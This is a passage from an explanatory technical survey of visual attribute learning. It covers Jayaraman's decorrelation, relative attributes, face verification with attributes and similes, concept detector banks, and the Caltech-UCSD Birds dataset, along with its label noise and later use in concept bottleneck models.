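Within-class selection fails if two properties also vary together inside a class. Suppose the photographs that show a car's wheels also show its metal side, while those without wheels are close-ups of the windscreen. Metal then separates the two groups of cars, so the method still selects it. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) raise this objection in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*. They add that a single class may have so few examples that chance correlations appear, and that the method needs instance-level labels, which Animals with Attributes does not have.

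Their alternative is to train all the attribute classifiers together and to tell the training algorithm which attributes are related in meaning. Colours form one group, for example, and textures another. If $w_d^{S_l}$ is the list of weights that the attributes in group $S_l$ give to feature $d$, training minimises

$$L(X, Y; W) + \lambda \sum_{d} \sum_{l} \left\lVert w_d^{S_l} \right\rVert_2 ,$$

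where $L$ is the usual classification error and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. If "red" and "brown" both give the same feature a weight of 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If they use two different features, it is 2. "Brown" and "furry" belong to different groups, so they pay 2 in either case. The discount draws "brown" towards features that also work for red and yellow, which are likely to be colour features, even if every brown animal in the training set is furry.

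Jayaraman and colleagues tested the method on 25 of the aPascal/aYahoo attributes. The scores below are mean average precision, which is higher when a classifier more consistently ranks images with an attribute above images without it.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Within-class selection | Grouped training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.299 |
| Familiar classes, atypical images | 0.285 | 0.278 | 0.332 |
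| Familiar classes, all images | 0.377 | 0.360 | 0.302 |

Atypical images show an object that looks different from a typical member of its class, such as a cat whose ears are hidden. Grouped training does better when attributes appear in unusual combinations and worse when they appear in the usual ones, as expected if the model has stopped relying on those combinations. The score on familiar classes dropped by a fifth here, although Jayaraman and colleagues call the losses mild. Correlated cues are often useful. In a blurred photograph, recognising other parts of a bird may be the best way to predict feathers.

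The table also shows that, on new classes, within-class selection did no better than ordinary training, which casts some doubt on the method. This test used fewer attributes and a different final classifier from the 2009 experiments, so it was not an exact repetition, but the large gains reported in 2009 may depend on the set-up.

Better attribute detection did not always improve naming. When Jayaraman and colleagues fed their attribute predictions into DAP, grouped training raised zero-shot accuracy on Animals with Attributes from 26.3 to 30.6 per cent, but lowered it from 20.1 to 19.4 per cent on the aYahoo classes. They suspect that 25 attributes are too few for DAP to work reliably.

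### Relative attributes

A yes-or-no label suits "has wheel" but not "smiling". People may disagree about whether a faint smile counts, and still agree on which of two people is smiling more. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, therefore trained a ranking function for each attribute, $r(x) = w \cdot x$, from comparisons between images. If image $i$ shows more of the attribute than image $j$, its score should be higher by at least 1. If the two are about equal, their scores should be too. Usually no $w$ satisfies every comparison, so training minimises

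$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\left(\sum \xi_{ij}^2 + \sum \gamma_{ij}^2\right),$$

where $\xi_{ij}$ is the amount by which an ordered pair falls short of the required difference, $\gamma_{ij}$ is the gap between two images that should score the same, and $C$ sets how heavily these violations count.

The confidence of an ordinary "smiling" classifier is a poor substitute for such a score, because the classifier is trained to separate smiling faces from unsmiling ones, not to order the faces within each group. On pairs of new images, the ranking functions gave the right order 89 per cent of the time for outdoor scenes and 82 per cent for faces, compared with 80 and 67 per cent for classifier scores.

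The face result needs some caution because a colleague of the researchers ranked eight celebrities rather than their individual photographs. Miley Cyrus ranks above Jared Leto for smiling, so every picture of her counts as more smiling than every picture of him. The test used the same ranking, so the 82 per cent may partly measure how well the program tells the celebrities apart.

Comparisons can also define a new class. If someone says that bears are furrier than giraffes but less furry than rabbits, the program sets the average furriness score for bears halfway between the other two. If giraffes average 1 and rabbits average 5, bears get 3. The program models each class as a bell-shaped distribution around its average scores and assigns a photograph to the class under which the photograph's scores are most likely.

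Parikh and Grauman also tested whether people could use the descriptions, which to their knowledge nobody had measured before. Eighteen participants read descriptions based on three attributes and chose the matching image from three candidates. They picked correctly 48 per cent of the time with relative descriptions ("more smiling than" one reference picture, "less smiling than" another) and 34 per cent of the time with yes-or-no descriptions, about the same as guessing.

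Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012), in *Relative Attributes for Enhanced Human-Machine Communication*, extended the idea to feedback. A shopper can ask for shoes that are shinier than the ones on the screen. Someone training a classifier can reject the label "forest" because the scene is too open, and the program then treats every image more open than that one as a negative example. Unlike an intervention in a bottleneck model, this correction changes the training data, so it can affect how the classifier later labels other images.

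A ranking function gives every image a number, so it can order almost any two images, including pairs that look the same to people. In *Just Noticeable Differences in Visual Attributes*, Yu and Grauman (2015) developed a separate model to predict when a difference is too small for a person to see.

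## Faces and scenes represented by the outputs of concept detectors

A list of attribute scores can also serve as the input to another classifier. Farhadi and colleagues identified objects from 64 predicted attributes, but this was slightly less accurate than using the base features directly. Groups working on faces, news video and scenes had more success with similar representations, though they differed on whether a score had to measure the concept it was named after.

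### From searching for faces to comparing them

The work on faces began with a search engine, which Neeraj Kumar, Peter Belhumeur and Shree Nayar presented in 2008. Users could search for "men with mustaches" or for indoor photos of smiling children. According to Columbia University's *FaceTracer* page, the collection held over 3.1 million faces from the internet. People labelled ten attributes by hand in a small part of the collection, and classifiers trained on that part labelled all the faces in advance. Such a search engine needs named attributes because users have to type them.

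A year later, *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) used such classifiers to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Existing programs made seemingly avoidable mistakes, such as confusing men with women. They also mistook one person for two when only the pose or lighting differed between photographs. The shape of a nose does not change between photographs, so a score for it should be more stable than the pixels.

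Like the unseen animals, the people in the test did not appear in the training set. But nobody had to write a row of attributes for them, because the second photograph replaced the written description.

The program works in three steps:

1. It finds the face, moves it to a standard position and measures colours, edges and gradient directions in regions such as the eyes and mouth.
2. It runs 65 attribute classifiers on these measurements. Each returns a score from −1 to 1, and the 65 scores form the face's trait vector, $C(I)$. Each classifier uses at most six types of measurement. The training procedure picks them one at a time, always adding the one that reduces errors the most.
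3. A final classifier $D$ compares the two trait vectors. Its output, $v(I_1, I_2) = D(C(I_1), C(I_2))$, should be positive if the photographs show the same person.

Before the comparison, the program combines the two scores for each trait, $a_i$ and $b_i$, into a pair of numbers:

$$p_i = \big(|a_i - b_i|,\; a_i b_i\big)\cdot g\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(a_i + b_i)\right),$$

where $g$ is a bell curve centred on zero. The first number measures how far apart the scores are. The second is positive if both classifiers gave the same answer and negative if they gave opposite answers. The bell curve gives more weight to scores near zero, where a small difference can change the answer.

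| Scores for one trait | Difference | Product | Pair after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.06, 0.18 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.08, −0.004 |
| 0.8 and −0.6 | 1.4 | −0.48 | 0.56, −0.19 |

Kumar and colleagues found that leaving out the product or the weighting changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

A person can interpret the trait vector but not the final step, a nonlinear classifier with 130 inputs from the traits. The classifier also receives six values for head pose and image quality, so the traits are not strictly a bottleneck, although these extra values probably reveal little about who is in the picture.

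### The labels and what they cost

Each attribute needed at least 500 example faces that had it and 500 that did not. Kumar and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, showed every image to three of them and kept a label only if all three agreed. In a month they collected over 125,000 confirmed labels for less than $5,000.

The agreement rule removes many doubtful cases, but one of the 65 attributes, "attractive woman", remains a matter of taste rather than a visible property.

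On held-out images, the classifiers for "smiling" and "frowning" were right about 95 per cent of the time, and the one for "eyeglasses" 92 per cent. Accuracy was only 81 per cent for "male", 67 per cent for "round jaw" and 64 per cent for "wavy hair".

One advantage of attributes, according to Kumar (2017) in *Describable Visual Attributes for Face Images*, is that describing people by them may take exponentially fewer classifiers than having one for each person. Thirty-three independent yes-or-no attributes have $2^{33}$ combinations, about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. But if each classifier is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all 33 are right on only about 3 per cent of photographs. The program therefore has to weigh graded scores instead of looking for an exact match.

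Some attributes, such as "flash lighting" and "blurry", describe the photograph instead of the person. In two pictures of the actress Halle Berry, the scores for flash and shiny skin differed sharply, while most other scores were similar. The final classifier has to learn from example pairs which differences to ignore.

### Similes did about as well as named attributes

Many features that help people recognise a face are hard to put into words. Kumar and colleagues therefore built a second set of classifiers, called similes, which compare part of a face with the same part of a reference person's face. For example, a simile might be that a mouth looks like Barack Obama's. For each reference person, they used up to 600 images of that person as positive training examples and images of other people as negative ones. The names of the people in the photographs served as labels, so nobody had to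 label traits.

The main test was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. It includes 6,000 test pairs.

| Input to the final classifier | Accuracy | Reduction in errors from the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| 65 attributes | 83.62% | 23.92% |
| Similes | 84.14% | 26.34% |
| Both | 85.29% | 31.68% |

The reductions imply that the previous best system was about 78.5 per cent accurate. A representation that people could read had therefore outperformed that system's large, uninterpretable set of hand-designed measurements of small image patches.

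Similes did slightly better than named attributes, by 0.52 percentage points, or about 31 of the 6,000 pairs. This difference is smaller than the variation that Kumar and colleagues report across the ten parts of the test, which was 1.58 points for attributes and 1.31 for similes. The simile method also used far more classifiers. It had 2,880, one for each combination of 60 reference people, eight regions of the face and six types of measurement, compared with 65 for the attributes.

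The result therefore shows that a representation can work about as well without names, and with labels that are easier to collect, but not that names reduce accuracy. The gain from combining the two sets suggests that each contained information the other lacked. For example, two people of different sexes may have similar eyes and noses, in which case an attribute classifier can separate them where similes might not.

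A simile such as "a nose like Owen Wilson's" means something to a person who knows his face, but it does not specify which property of the nose is similar.

### How people did on the same pairs

Kumar and colleagues also gave the LFW pairs to people, and averaged the answers of ten workers for each pair. Accuracy was 99.20 per cent on the original photographs and 97.53 per cent when only the face was visible. With the face blacked out and only the surroundings showing, it was still 94.27 per cent, well above the program's best score. Two pictures from the same press conference are likely to show the same person, whatever the face looks like. The attribute and simile classifiers used only the face region, so they could not take advantage of this. (An average of ten answers is usually better than one person's answer, so the figures probably overstate how well an individual would do.)

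Kumar and colleagues collected PubFig, with 60,000 photographs of 200 public figures, for a harder test. They used 60 of the figures as references for the similes and the other 140 for 20,000 test pairs. Columbia University lists an accuracy of 78.65 per cent for the attribute classifiers on PubFig, about five points lower than on LFW.

### Detector banks for video and scenes

Researchers who wanted to search video had used concept scores as features some years earlier. John Smith, Milind Naphade and Apostol Natsev of IBM introduced model vectors in 2003. The version in Natsev, Naphade and Smith (2004), in *Semantic Representation, Search and Mining of Multimedia Content*, has 46 detectors for concepts in television news, including "sky", "crowd", "studio setting" and "Bill Clinton". Over 100 researchers had annotated the training footage by hand. The detectors' confidence scores form the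 model vector, and the similarity of two clips $A$ and $B$ is

$$\text{Sim}(A, B) = \sum_{m=1}^{46} c_m[A]\, c_m[B],$$

where $c_m[A]$ is the score of detector $m$ on clip $A$. Suppose a beach clip scores 0.9 for sky, 0.8 for water and 0.1 for studio, and a sailing clip scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Their similarity is 0.72 + 0.72 + 0.01 = 1.45. A newsreader with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 has a similarity of only 0.26 to the beach.

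In searches on twelve topics, most of them outside the list of 46 concepts, model vectors had a mean average precision of 0.104, compared with 0.082 for the best low-level features. Both figures are low, so a user would still have had to look through many irrelevant clips.

Natsev and colleagues wanted every number in the shortened vector to keep its meaning, so they dropped whole concepts instead of using principal component analysis, a standard method that would have mixed the concepts together. Yet some of the detectors hardly worked. On held-out footage, average precision was 0.85 for "weather news" but only 0.0025 for "truck" and 0.0014 for "physical violence". Choosing the ten most reliable detectors gave results about 30 per cent better than choosing ten in alphabetical order.

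*Efficient Object Category Recognition Using Classemes* (Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon, 2010) used 2,659 classifiers, called classemes, each corresponding to a keyword and trained on images taken directly from Bing's image search. Torresani and colleagues accepted that a classifier trained this way often picks up "ancillary image characteristics" instead of the category in its name. A "wheel" detector that responds to metal, which Farhadi and colleagues tried to prevent, would be acceptable as a classeme if it helped to separate other classes. Torresani and colleagues stated that they did not intend the scores as annotations.

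Classemes were designed as a short description of an image that makes it quick to search for new categories. At 200 bytes per image, they reached 36 per cent accuracy on Caltech 256, a benchmark with 256 object classes. The best method of the time reached 42 per cent but required orders of magnitude more computation.

*Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2010) returned to meaningful detectors, this time for recognising scenes. A living room and a bedroom may have similar textures but contain different furniture. A companion paper, *Objects as Attributes for Scene Classification* (2010), proposed treating objects as the attributes of a scene.

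Object Bank has 200 detectors for common objects, including things such as sky and water that have no definite outline. Each detector learned from 100 to 200 images in which people had drawn boxes around the object. The program runs every detector across the image at 12 sizes. It then takes the highest response in the whole image, in each quarter and in each sixteenth, which makes 21 regions. A detector thus contributes 12 × 21 = 252 numbers. (Li and colleagues give 44,604 as the total, which corresponds to 177 detectors, not 200.)

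| Scene dataset | Object Bank | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 natural scenes | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| 8 sports events | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 37.6% | 26% |

To see which objects mattered for each scene, Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier with a grouped penalty like the one Jayaraman and colleagues later used for attributes. Here each group contains all the weights for one object, so the classifier tends to drop whole objects. Sailboats and sky had high weights for sailing scenes, and the objects kept for beaches included sky, water and sand.

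These weights are easy to read, but they do not prove that the objects themselves made the classifier accurate. As a control, Li and colleagues replaced the trained detectors with ones that had random weights. Accuracy fell, which shows that training the detectors helped. Testing whether their meaning also helped would require a comparison with equally well-trained detectors that had no names, such as the unnamed attributes of Farhadi and colleagues.

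Another result suggests that some of the useful information had little to do with the named objects. When the program kept only the position and score of each detected object, accuracy on the 15 natural scenes was 62.0 per cent, compared with 80.9 per cent for the full set of responses. The full set includes weak responses in places where the object is absent. For example, a boat detector may respond faintly to any long horizontal edge, and a scene classifier can use those edges even if there is no boat.

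### End-to-end networks take over

All these detectors started from hand-designed measurements of colours, edges and gradients. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the yearly ImageNet competition with a network that learned its features from the pixels. The right label was missing from its five best guesses on 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The runner-up had no layer of named concepts, so the competition did not test attributes directly. But researchers could now learn features that worked much better than those the attribute classifiers used.

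Two years later, *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) came close to human accuracy on LFW with a nine-layer network. The network had more than 120 million parameters and was trained on four million photographs of over 4,000 people. The system first used a 3D model of the face to correct the pose, so it was not fully end-to-end. The network then learned its own representation, without prescribed traits in any layer.

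| On the LFW pairs | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes and similes (2009) | 85.29% | 14.71% |
| DeepFace (2014) | 97.35% | 2.65% |
| People, face only | 97.53% | 2.47% |
| People, whole photograph | 99.20% | 0.80% |

DeepFace made 82 per cent fewer errors than the system of Kumar and colleagues, but earlier methods had already achieved most of that improvement. Taigman and colleagues report that DeepFace reduced the errors of the best existing method by more than 27 per cent, so that method was already about 96.4 per cent accurate.

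Both systems were tested on LFW, but their training data were very different. Both learned from photographs outside LFW, and Huang and Learned-Miller (2014), in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, name such outside data as a major obstacle to fair comparison. Kumar and colleagues had about 125,000 attribute labels and the photographs of 60 reference people. DeepFace had about a thousand photographs for each of more than 4,000 people. Like the simile classifiers, it learned from people's identities, so its builders could expand the training set without having anyone label traits such as jaws or eyebrows.

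### Did the named traits cause the lower accuracy?

On LFW, a large network trained on millions of faces was more accurate than 65 small classifiers and a set of simile classifiers. This result does not establish that an intermediate layer that people can understand must reduce accuracy.

A reasonable argument supports the inference. Two people can match on all 65 attributes, as the cats and dogs in aPascal did on theirs, whereas an unrestricted network can use any other difference between their faces. Any fixed vocabulary may leave out something that matters, and the gain from adding similes to the attributes suggests that these 65 did.

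The accuracy lost by classifying images from named concepts depends on the task and the vocabulary. When Li and colleagues classified nine kinds of scene using human labels of the objects present, accuracy was 90 per cent, higher than any of the automatic methods they compared. In that case, the list of objects contained enough information for a better result, and much of the loss came from errors in detecting the objects. Better features can reduce such errors while keeping the layer of named concepts.

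DeepFace also differed from the earlier system in training data, model size and pose correction, any of which could account for part of the improvement. To measure how much accuracy a network loses by relying on concepts people can understand, researchers would have to train the same network on the same images with and without a concept layer, as Koh and colleagues did in 2020.

A network trained without attribute labels may still contain information about attributes. *Leveraging Mid-Level Deep Representations For Predicting Face Attributes in the Wild* (2016) describes linear classifiers that predict attributes from the layers of a face-recognition network. They improved on the best earlier results on two large datasets, one of them CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes. Kumar and colleagues had done the reverse, using attributes to work out identity.

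## The Caltech birds and the reuse of attribute datasets

By 2014 end-to-end networks recognised faces far better than attribute classifiers did, but later researchers still used the labels collected for attribute research. The best example is Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB, a dataset built to help amateurs identify birds. In 2020 Koh and colleagues used it to test concept bottleneck models, and many other researchers have tested concept models on it since.

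### Why birds

The dataset grew out of Visipedia, which *Visipedia Tool Ecosystem for Dataset Curation and Annotation* (Belongie) describes as a user-generated encyclopedia of visual knowledge. *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) presented the first edition, with 6,033 photographs of 200 species. The researchers searched Flickr for each species name, and Mechanical Turk workers checked whether the bird was in the picture and drew a box around it.

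The attributes came from whatbird.com, a website that identifies birds from how they look. The dataset's first edition had 25 questions about features such as belly colour, with 288 possible answers. Three to five workers answered each question and marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely".

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) roughly doubled the collection to 11,788 photographs and extended the list to 28 questions and 312 yes-or-no attributes. Belly colour accounts for 15 of the attributes. Every attribute is visible, unlike "smart" in the animal table, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird.

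The new edition also records the positions of 15 body parts. Wah and colleagues pointed out that Animals with Attributes lacks this information, although an attribute like "blue belly" refers to a particular part of the image. Five workers clicked on each part, and the median of their clicks became the recorded position. For example, if one worker clicked on the wrong part and the horizontal coordinates were 101, 103, 104, 106 and 390, the median would be 104, while the average would be about 161.

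Wah and colleagues chose a single domain, birds, to keep the research manageable. Birds share the same parts but differ greatly in shape, as pelicans and sparrows do, and even experts find some sparrow species hard to tell apart. A program given the true part positions named the species correctly 17.3 per cent of the time. Without them, its accuracy was 10.3 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing.

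### Twenty questions about a bird

Almost anyone can describe the colour of a bird's wings, even though few people can name a pied-billed grebe. Branson, Wah and colleagues (2010) relied on this difference in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* to build a visual version of twenty questions, in which the user supplies the bird's attributes and the program identifies the species.

Let $x$ be the photograph, $c$ a species and $U = (u_1, \dots, u_t)$ the user's answers so far. An image classifier gives $p(c \mid x)$. Answers collected from Mechanical Turk give $p(u_i \mid c)$, the probability that a person looking at species $c$ will answer $u_i$. The program combines them with Bayes' rule:

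$$p(c \mid x, U) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(u_i \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(u_i \mid c')}.$$

The rule treats the answers as independent once the species is known, much as Direct Attribute Prediction treats its attributes. Suppose only three species are possible, and the user answers "yes" when asked whether the belly is white.

| Species | From the photograph | Chance of a "yes" | Product | After the answer |
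|---|---|---|---|---|
| indigo bunting | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| blue jay | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.87 |
| blue grosbeak | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

One answer moves the blue jay from second place to a clear lead. The bunting stays possible, because people make mistakes and the program allows for them. A later version of the system, which Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, describe, estimates the chance of a "yes" as

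$$\hat{p}(\text{yes} \mid c) = \frac{\beta\,\bar{p} + n_{\text{yes}}}{\beta + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded answers for the species, $n_{\text{yes}}$ the number that were "yes", and $\bar{p}$ the share of "yes" answers across all species. The constant $\beta$ acts as a number of imaginary extra answers. If none of ten workers saw a white belly on a bunting, but 30 per cent of all answers to the question were "yes", then with $\beta = 2$ the estimate is 0.6 / 12 = 0.05.

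The program asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$H(c \mid x, U) - \sum_{u} p(u \mid x, U)\, H(c \mid x, U, u),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the species. In the example, the entropy is 1.49 bits before the question about the belly and on average 1.05 bits after it, a gain of about 0.43 bits. Asking whether the bird has any blue on it would gain almost nothing, since all three species do.

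In the lecture *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, Hays reports that the 2010 system was right 19 per cent of the time with the image classifier alone, 66 per cent with users' answers alone, and 69 per cent with both. The classifier thus added little accuracy, but it cut the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43 when users could stop as soon as the program showed them the right species. Hays lists as a weakness that this experiment assumed users always recognise the right species when they see it, and also asks whether going from eleven questions to six is much of an improvement.

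By 2014 the system also asked users to click on body parts and choose from lists of answers. The average time to identify a bird in the 2011 edition had fallen from 58.4 seconds to 20.5, and the program's accuracy without any help had risen to 56.8 per cent. In a small experiment, expert birdwatchers reached about 93 per cent on the same photographs. They missed some because they normally also rely on a bird's song, behaviour and location.

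Branson and colleagues considered replacing the recorded answers with a field guide's description of each species. They could then add a species without new experiments with people, as with the table of animals used for zero-shot learning. But they expected recorded answers to work better when there were enough of them, because a yes-or-no description loses information about how people respond.

### From 312 attributes to 112

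CUB already had the class and concept labels needed to train a bottleneck model, including about 3.7 million attribute values, so nobody had to pay to collect them again. Zero-shot researchers had also been using the dataset, and Xian and colleagues include it among their benchmarks.

Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels too noisy to use directly. In the 2011 edition, each label came from a single worker without special knowledge of birds, and some of the options are so similar that one worker may call a belly red while another calls it rufous, a reddish brown.

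Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. This assumes that all birds of a species look alike. They say that this is mostly true, but that some birds differ by sex or age and some parts are hidden. Male cardinals, for example, are red, while females are mostly brown. If 35 of 60 cardinal photographs show males, the vote labels all 60 birds as having red feathers.

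A split vote can also remove a property altogether. Suppose 45 per cent of a species' belly-colour labels are red and 40 per cent are rufous. Neither colour has a majority, so both values become 0, even though most workers saw some shade of red. The twenty-questions program would have kept 0.45 and 0.40 as probabilities.

After the vote, Koh and colleagues dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, because such attributes are too rare to learn well. This left 112 of the 312. Together, the two steps reduced the 3.7 million original values to a table of 200 species by 112 attributes.

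### Predicting concepts by recognising the species

Because the concept values are fixed by species, a model can predict them without detecting any of them. It only has to recognise the species and return that species' row of the table. Indirect Attribute Prediction did this by design, but a bottleneck model is supposed to predict the concepts before the species.

Such a shortcut can achieve very high concept accuracy. Suppose a network recognises the species in 80 per cent of the photographs and otherwise picks a similar bird whose row matches the correct one on 90 per cent of the attributes. Its concept accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, even though it has no detector for crowns or bellies.

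The next table compares this network with one that detects the colour of the crown, the top of the bird's head.

| Photograph | Label for "blue crown" | Species lookup | Crown detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary blue jay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue jay with its head behind a leaf | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blue jay with a yellow crown | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the second photograph, the lookup's output matches the label and the detector's does not, so training on such labels favors the shortcut. Only the third photograph reveals the shortcut, and the dataset contains no such bird. Testing on species absent from training, as Lampert and colleagues did with animals, would also help tell the two networks apart, but Koh and colleagues tested on new photographs of the same 200 species.

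Real models appear to take this shortcut, at least in part. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes two experiments. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected each concept prediction and found that they included irrelevant background as well as the relevant part of the image. In 2024, Raman and colleagues covered the part of the image that showed a concept, and the models still predicted some concepts that were completely hidden.

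Wah and colleagues warn on the dataset's download page that some of its images also occur in ImageNet. Koh and colleagues, like many others, started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so their network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

### Scenes and faces

Researchers have reused two other attribute datasets for concept work, both with labels for each image. Genevieve Patterson and James Hays introduced SUN Attributes in 2012, and Ziwei Liu and colleagues introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2015).

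| | Caltech-UCSD Birds | SUN Attributes | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 11,788 | 14,340 | 202,599 |
| Classes | 200 species | 717 kinds of scene | 10,177 people |
| Attributes | 312 | 102 | 40 |
| Level of labels | image, later often species | image | image |
| Original purpose | telling similar species apart | describing scenes beyond their category | predicting face attributes |
| Later use | zero-shot tests, concept bottlenecks | zero-shot tests, concept models | concept models, tests of bias |

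Patterson and Hays collected attributes because scenes, unlike most objects, do not fit neatly into categories. Their list includes activities such as farming, materials such as carpet, and spatial properties such as "enclosed". In *Attributes*, Hays gives a total of over four million labels, or about three for each pair of image and attribute. The better workers were about 92 per cent accurate.

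CelebA is less open to the shortcut, because the same person may smile in one photograph and not in another. However, its only natural classes are the people, and an attribute such as "smiling" is a poor basis for identifying a person. Researchers who use it for concept models therefore have to choose another label to predict, often one they build from the attributes.

### How reliable the labels are

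Labels for single images avoid the problem of fixed rows, but they contain more errors. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2023), Haiyu Wu and colleagues had two people label CelebA faces independently. The two agreed at least 95 per cent of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. For "high cheekbones", "pointed nose" and "oval face", their agreement was close to chance.

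CelebA also contains 5,068 duplicate appearances of a face. Depending on the attribute, between 10 and 860 of these have contradictory labels. Some of the errors were avoidable. People can label beards consistently, but Wu and colleagues estimated that up to 40 per cent of the faces labelled as having a beard did not have one. Better instructions might fix the beard labels, but probably not the labels for oval faces, because people don't seem to share a definition of "oval".

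In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) compared the labels of single bird photographs with the species vote on 17 attributes and report only 57.5 per cent agreement. This figure appears to cover photographs of species that have the attribute according to the vote. A majority vote guarantees agreement of more than half in that group, so many of these votes must have been close. When they also counted attributes that a species lacks, agreement rose to 79.4 per cent.

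Volunteers who knew about birds might have produced better labels. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) built another bird dataset with the help of such volunteers and found them significantly more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers.

But some of the disagreement comes from the photographs, so better annotators would not remove it. In an example from Branson and colleagues, workers were sure of an ivory gull's eye colour but very unsure of its leg colour. A poor photograph of a whip-poor-will, a nocturnal bird, received many answers marked "guessing".

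Katherine Collins and colleagues argue in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) that concept models should account for such doubts. Most experiments on interventions assume that the person correcting a concept is certain and right. The team asked people to relabel some of the birds with degrees of confidence, and released the result as CUB-S. They then tested how existing models handle uncertain corrections, and found that training on uncertain labels may help models handle them. Branson's program had used people's uncertainty in a similar way in 2010, before the majority vote removed it from the data.

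### Blue jays with yellow crowns

Bader and colleagues created SUB, a set of synthetic images that fills a gap in the Caltech birds dataset. Each image shows a familiar species with one attribute swapped for another, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator prompted for such a bird usually draws an ordinary blue jay instead.

The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Bader and colleagues run it twice in parallel from the same noise, once for "a Blue Jay with a yellow crown" and once for any bird with a yellow crown. If $\epsilon_i^R$ and $\epsilon_i^G$ are the two runs' noise predictions at position $i$, the blue jay's run uses

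$$\bar{\epsilon}_i^R = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\epsilon_i^R + \epsilon_i^G\right) & \text{if } |\epsilon_i^R - \epsilon_i^G| \le q, \\[4pt] \epsilon_i^R & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $q$ is high at first, so the two images develop together and the yellow crown carries over. The threshold then falls until the runs are independent and the first can finish as a blue jay. The second image is thrown away at the end.

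The method often fails, so Bader and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute. They used a visual question-answering model to discard images without the new attribute, and kept at most the best 50 per combination. After people checked samples for each attribute, the dataset had 38,400 images, with 33 species and 32 substituted attributes.

The main test uses the 17 of these attributes that are also in the usual set of 112. A model should predict the new attribute and not the old one.

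| | New attribute reported | Old attribute not reported | Accuracy on real birds, same attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, species labels | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck, image labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| Separate network per concept | 0.4% | 100% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

(The two bottlenecks in the table learned concepts and species separately. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The last figure for people is the agreement between image labels and the species vote.)

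The bottleneck with species labels was almost always right on real birds. But in nearly half of the synthetic images, it still predicted the old attribute, as a model would if it identified the species and looked up its usual attributes. Its high accuracy on real birds is therefore poor evidence that it detects the attributes.

Bader and colleagues conclude that all these models infer concepts from the species, but their results support this better for some models than for others. They note that every model found the new attribute less often than the 50 per cent expected from random answers. But most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model that has learned to answer "no" will also score below 50 per cent. The separate networks almost always answered "no". The concept embedding model usually did not report the old attribute, so a simple species lookup does not explain its errors.

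Image labels did not solve the problem either. The bottleneck trained on them dropped the old attribute more often but detected the new one less often. Even if every photograph were labeled correctly, all the blue jays in the training set would have blue crowns, so a network could still predict the crown's color from the rest of the bird.

Vision-language models, which are trained without a table of species and attributes, had similar difficulties. They had to choose one option from a group, such as the possible crown colours, and random choice would have been right 9.3 per cent of the time. The best model, EVA-CLIP, chose the new attribute in 46.8 per cent of the images, compared with 92.4 per cent for people. Every model chose the old attribute at least 18.3 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

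## From attribute tables to word vectors and image-text models

The vision-language models that Bader and colleagues tested on synthetic birds learned from captions instead of an attribute table. Computer vision moved from tables to captions in stages. In 2013 one group began to treat each row of the table as a vector to match against an image, and another group replaced the row with a vector computed from Wikipedia. In 2021 CLIP learned image and text vectors together. At each stage new classes became easier to add, but people could read less of the class description.

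### Matching an image to a row of the table

Akata and colleagues shared the objection that Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP) optimises the attributes when the user wants the class. They also found it hard to add other information to DAP, such as a few labelled photographs of a new class or a family tree of species. Their method, Attribute Label Embedding (ALE), gives each class the score

$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^{\top} W \varphi(y),$$

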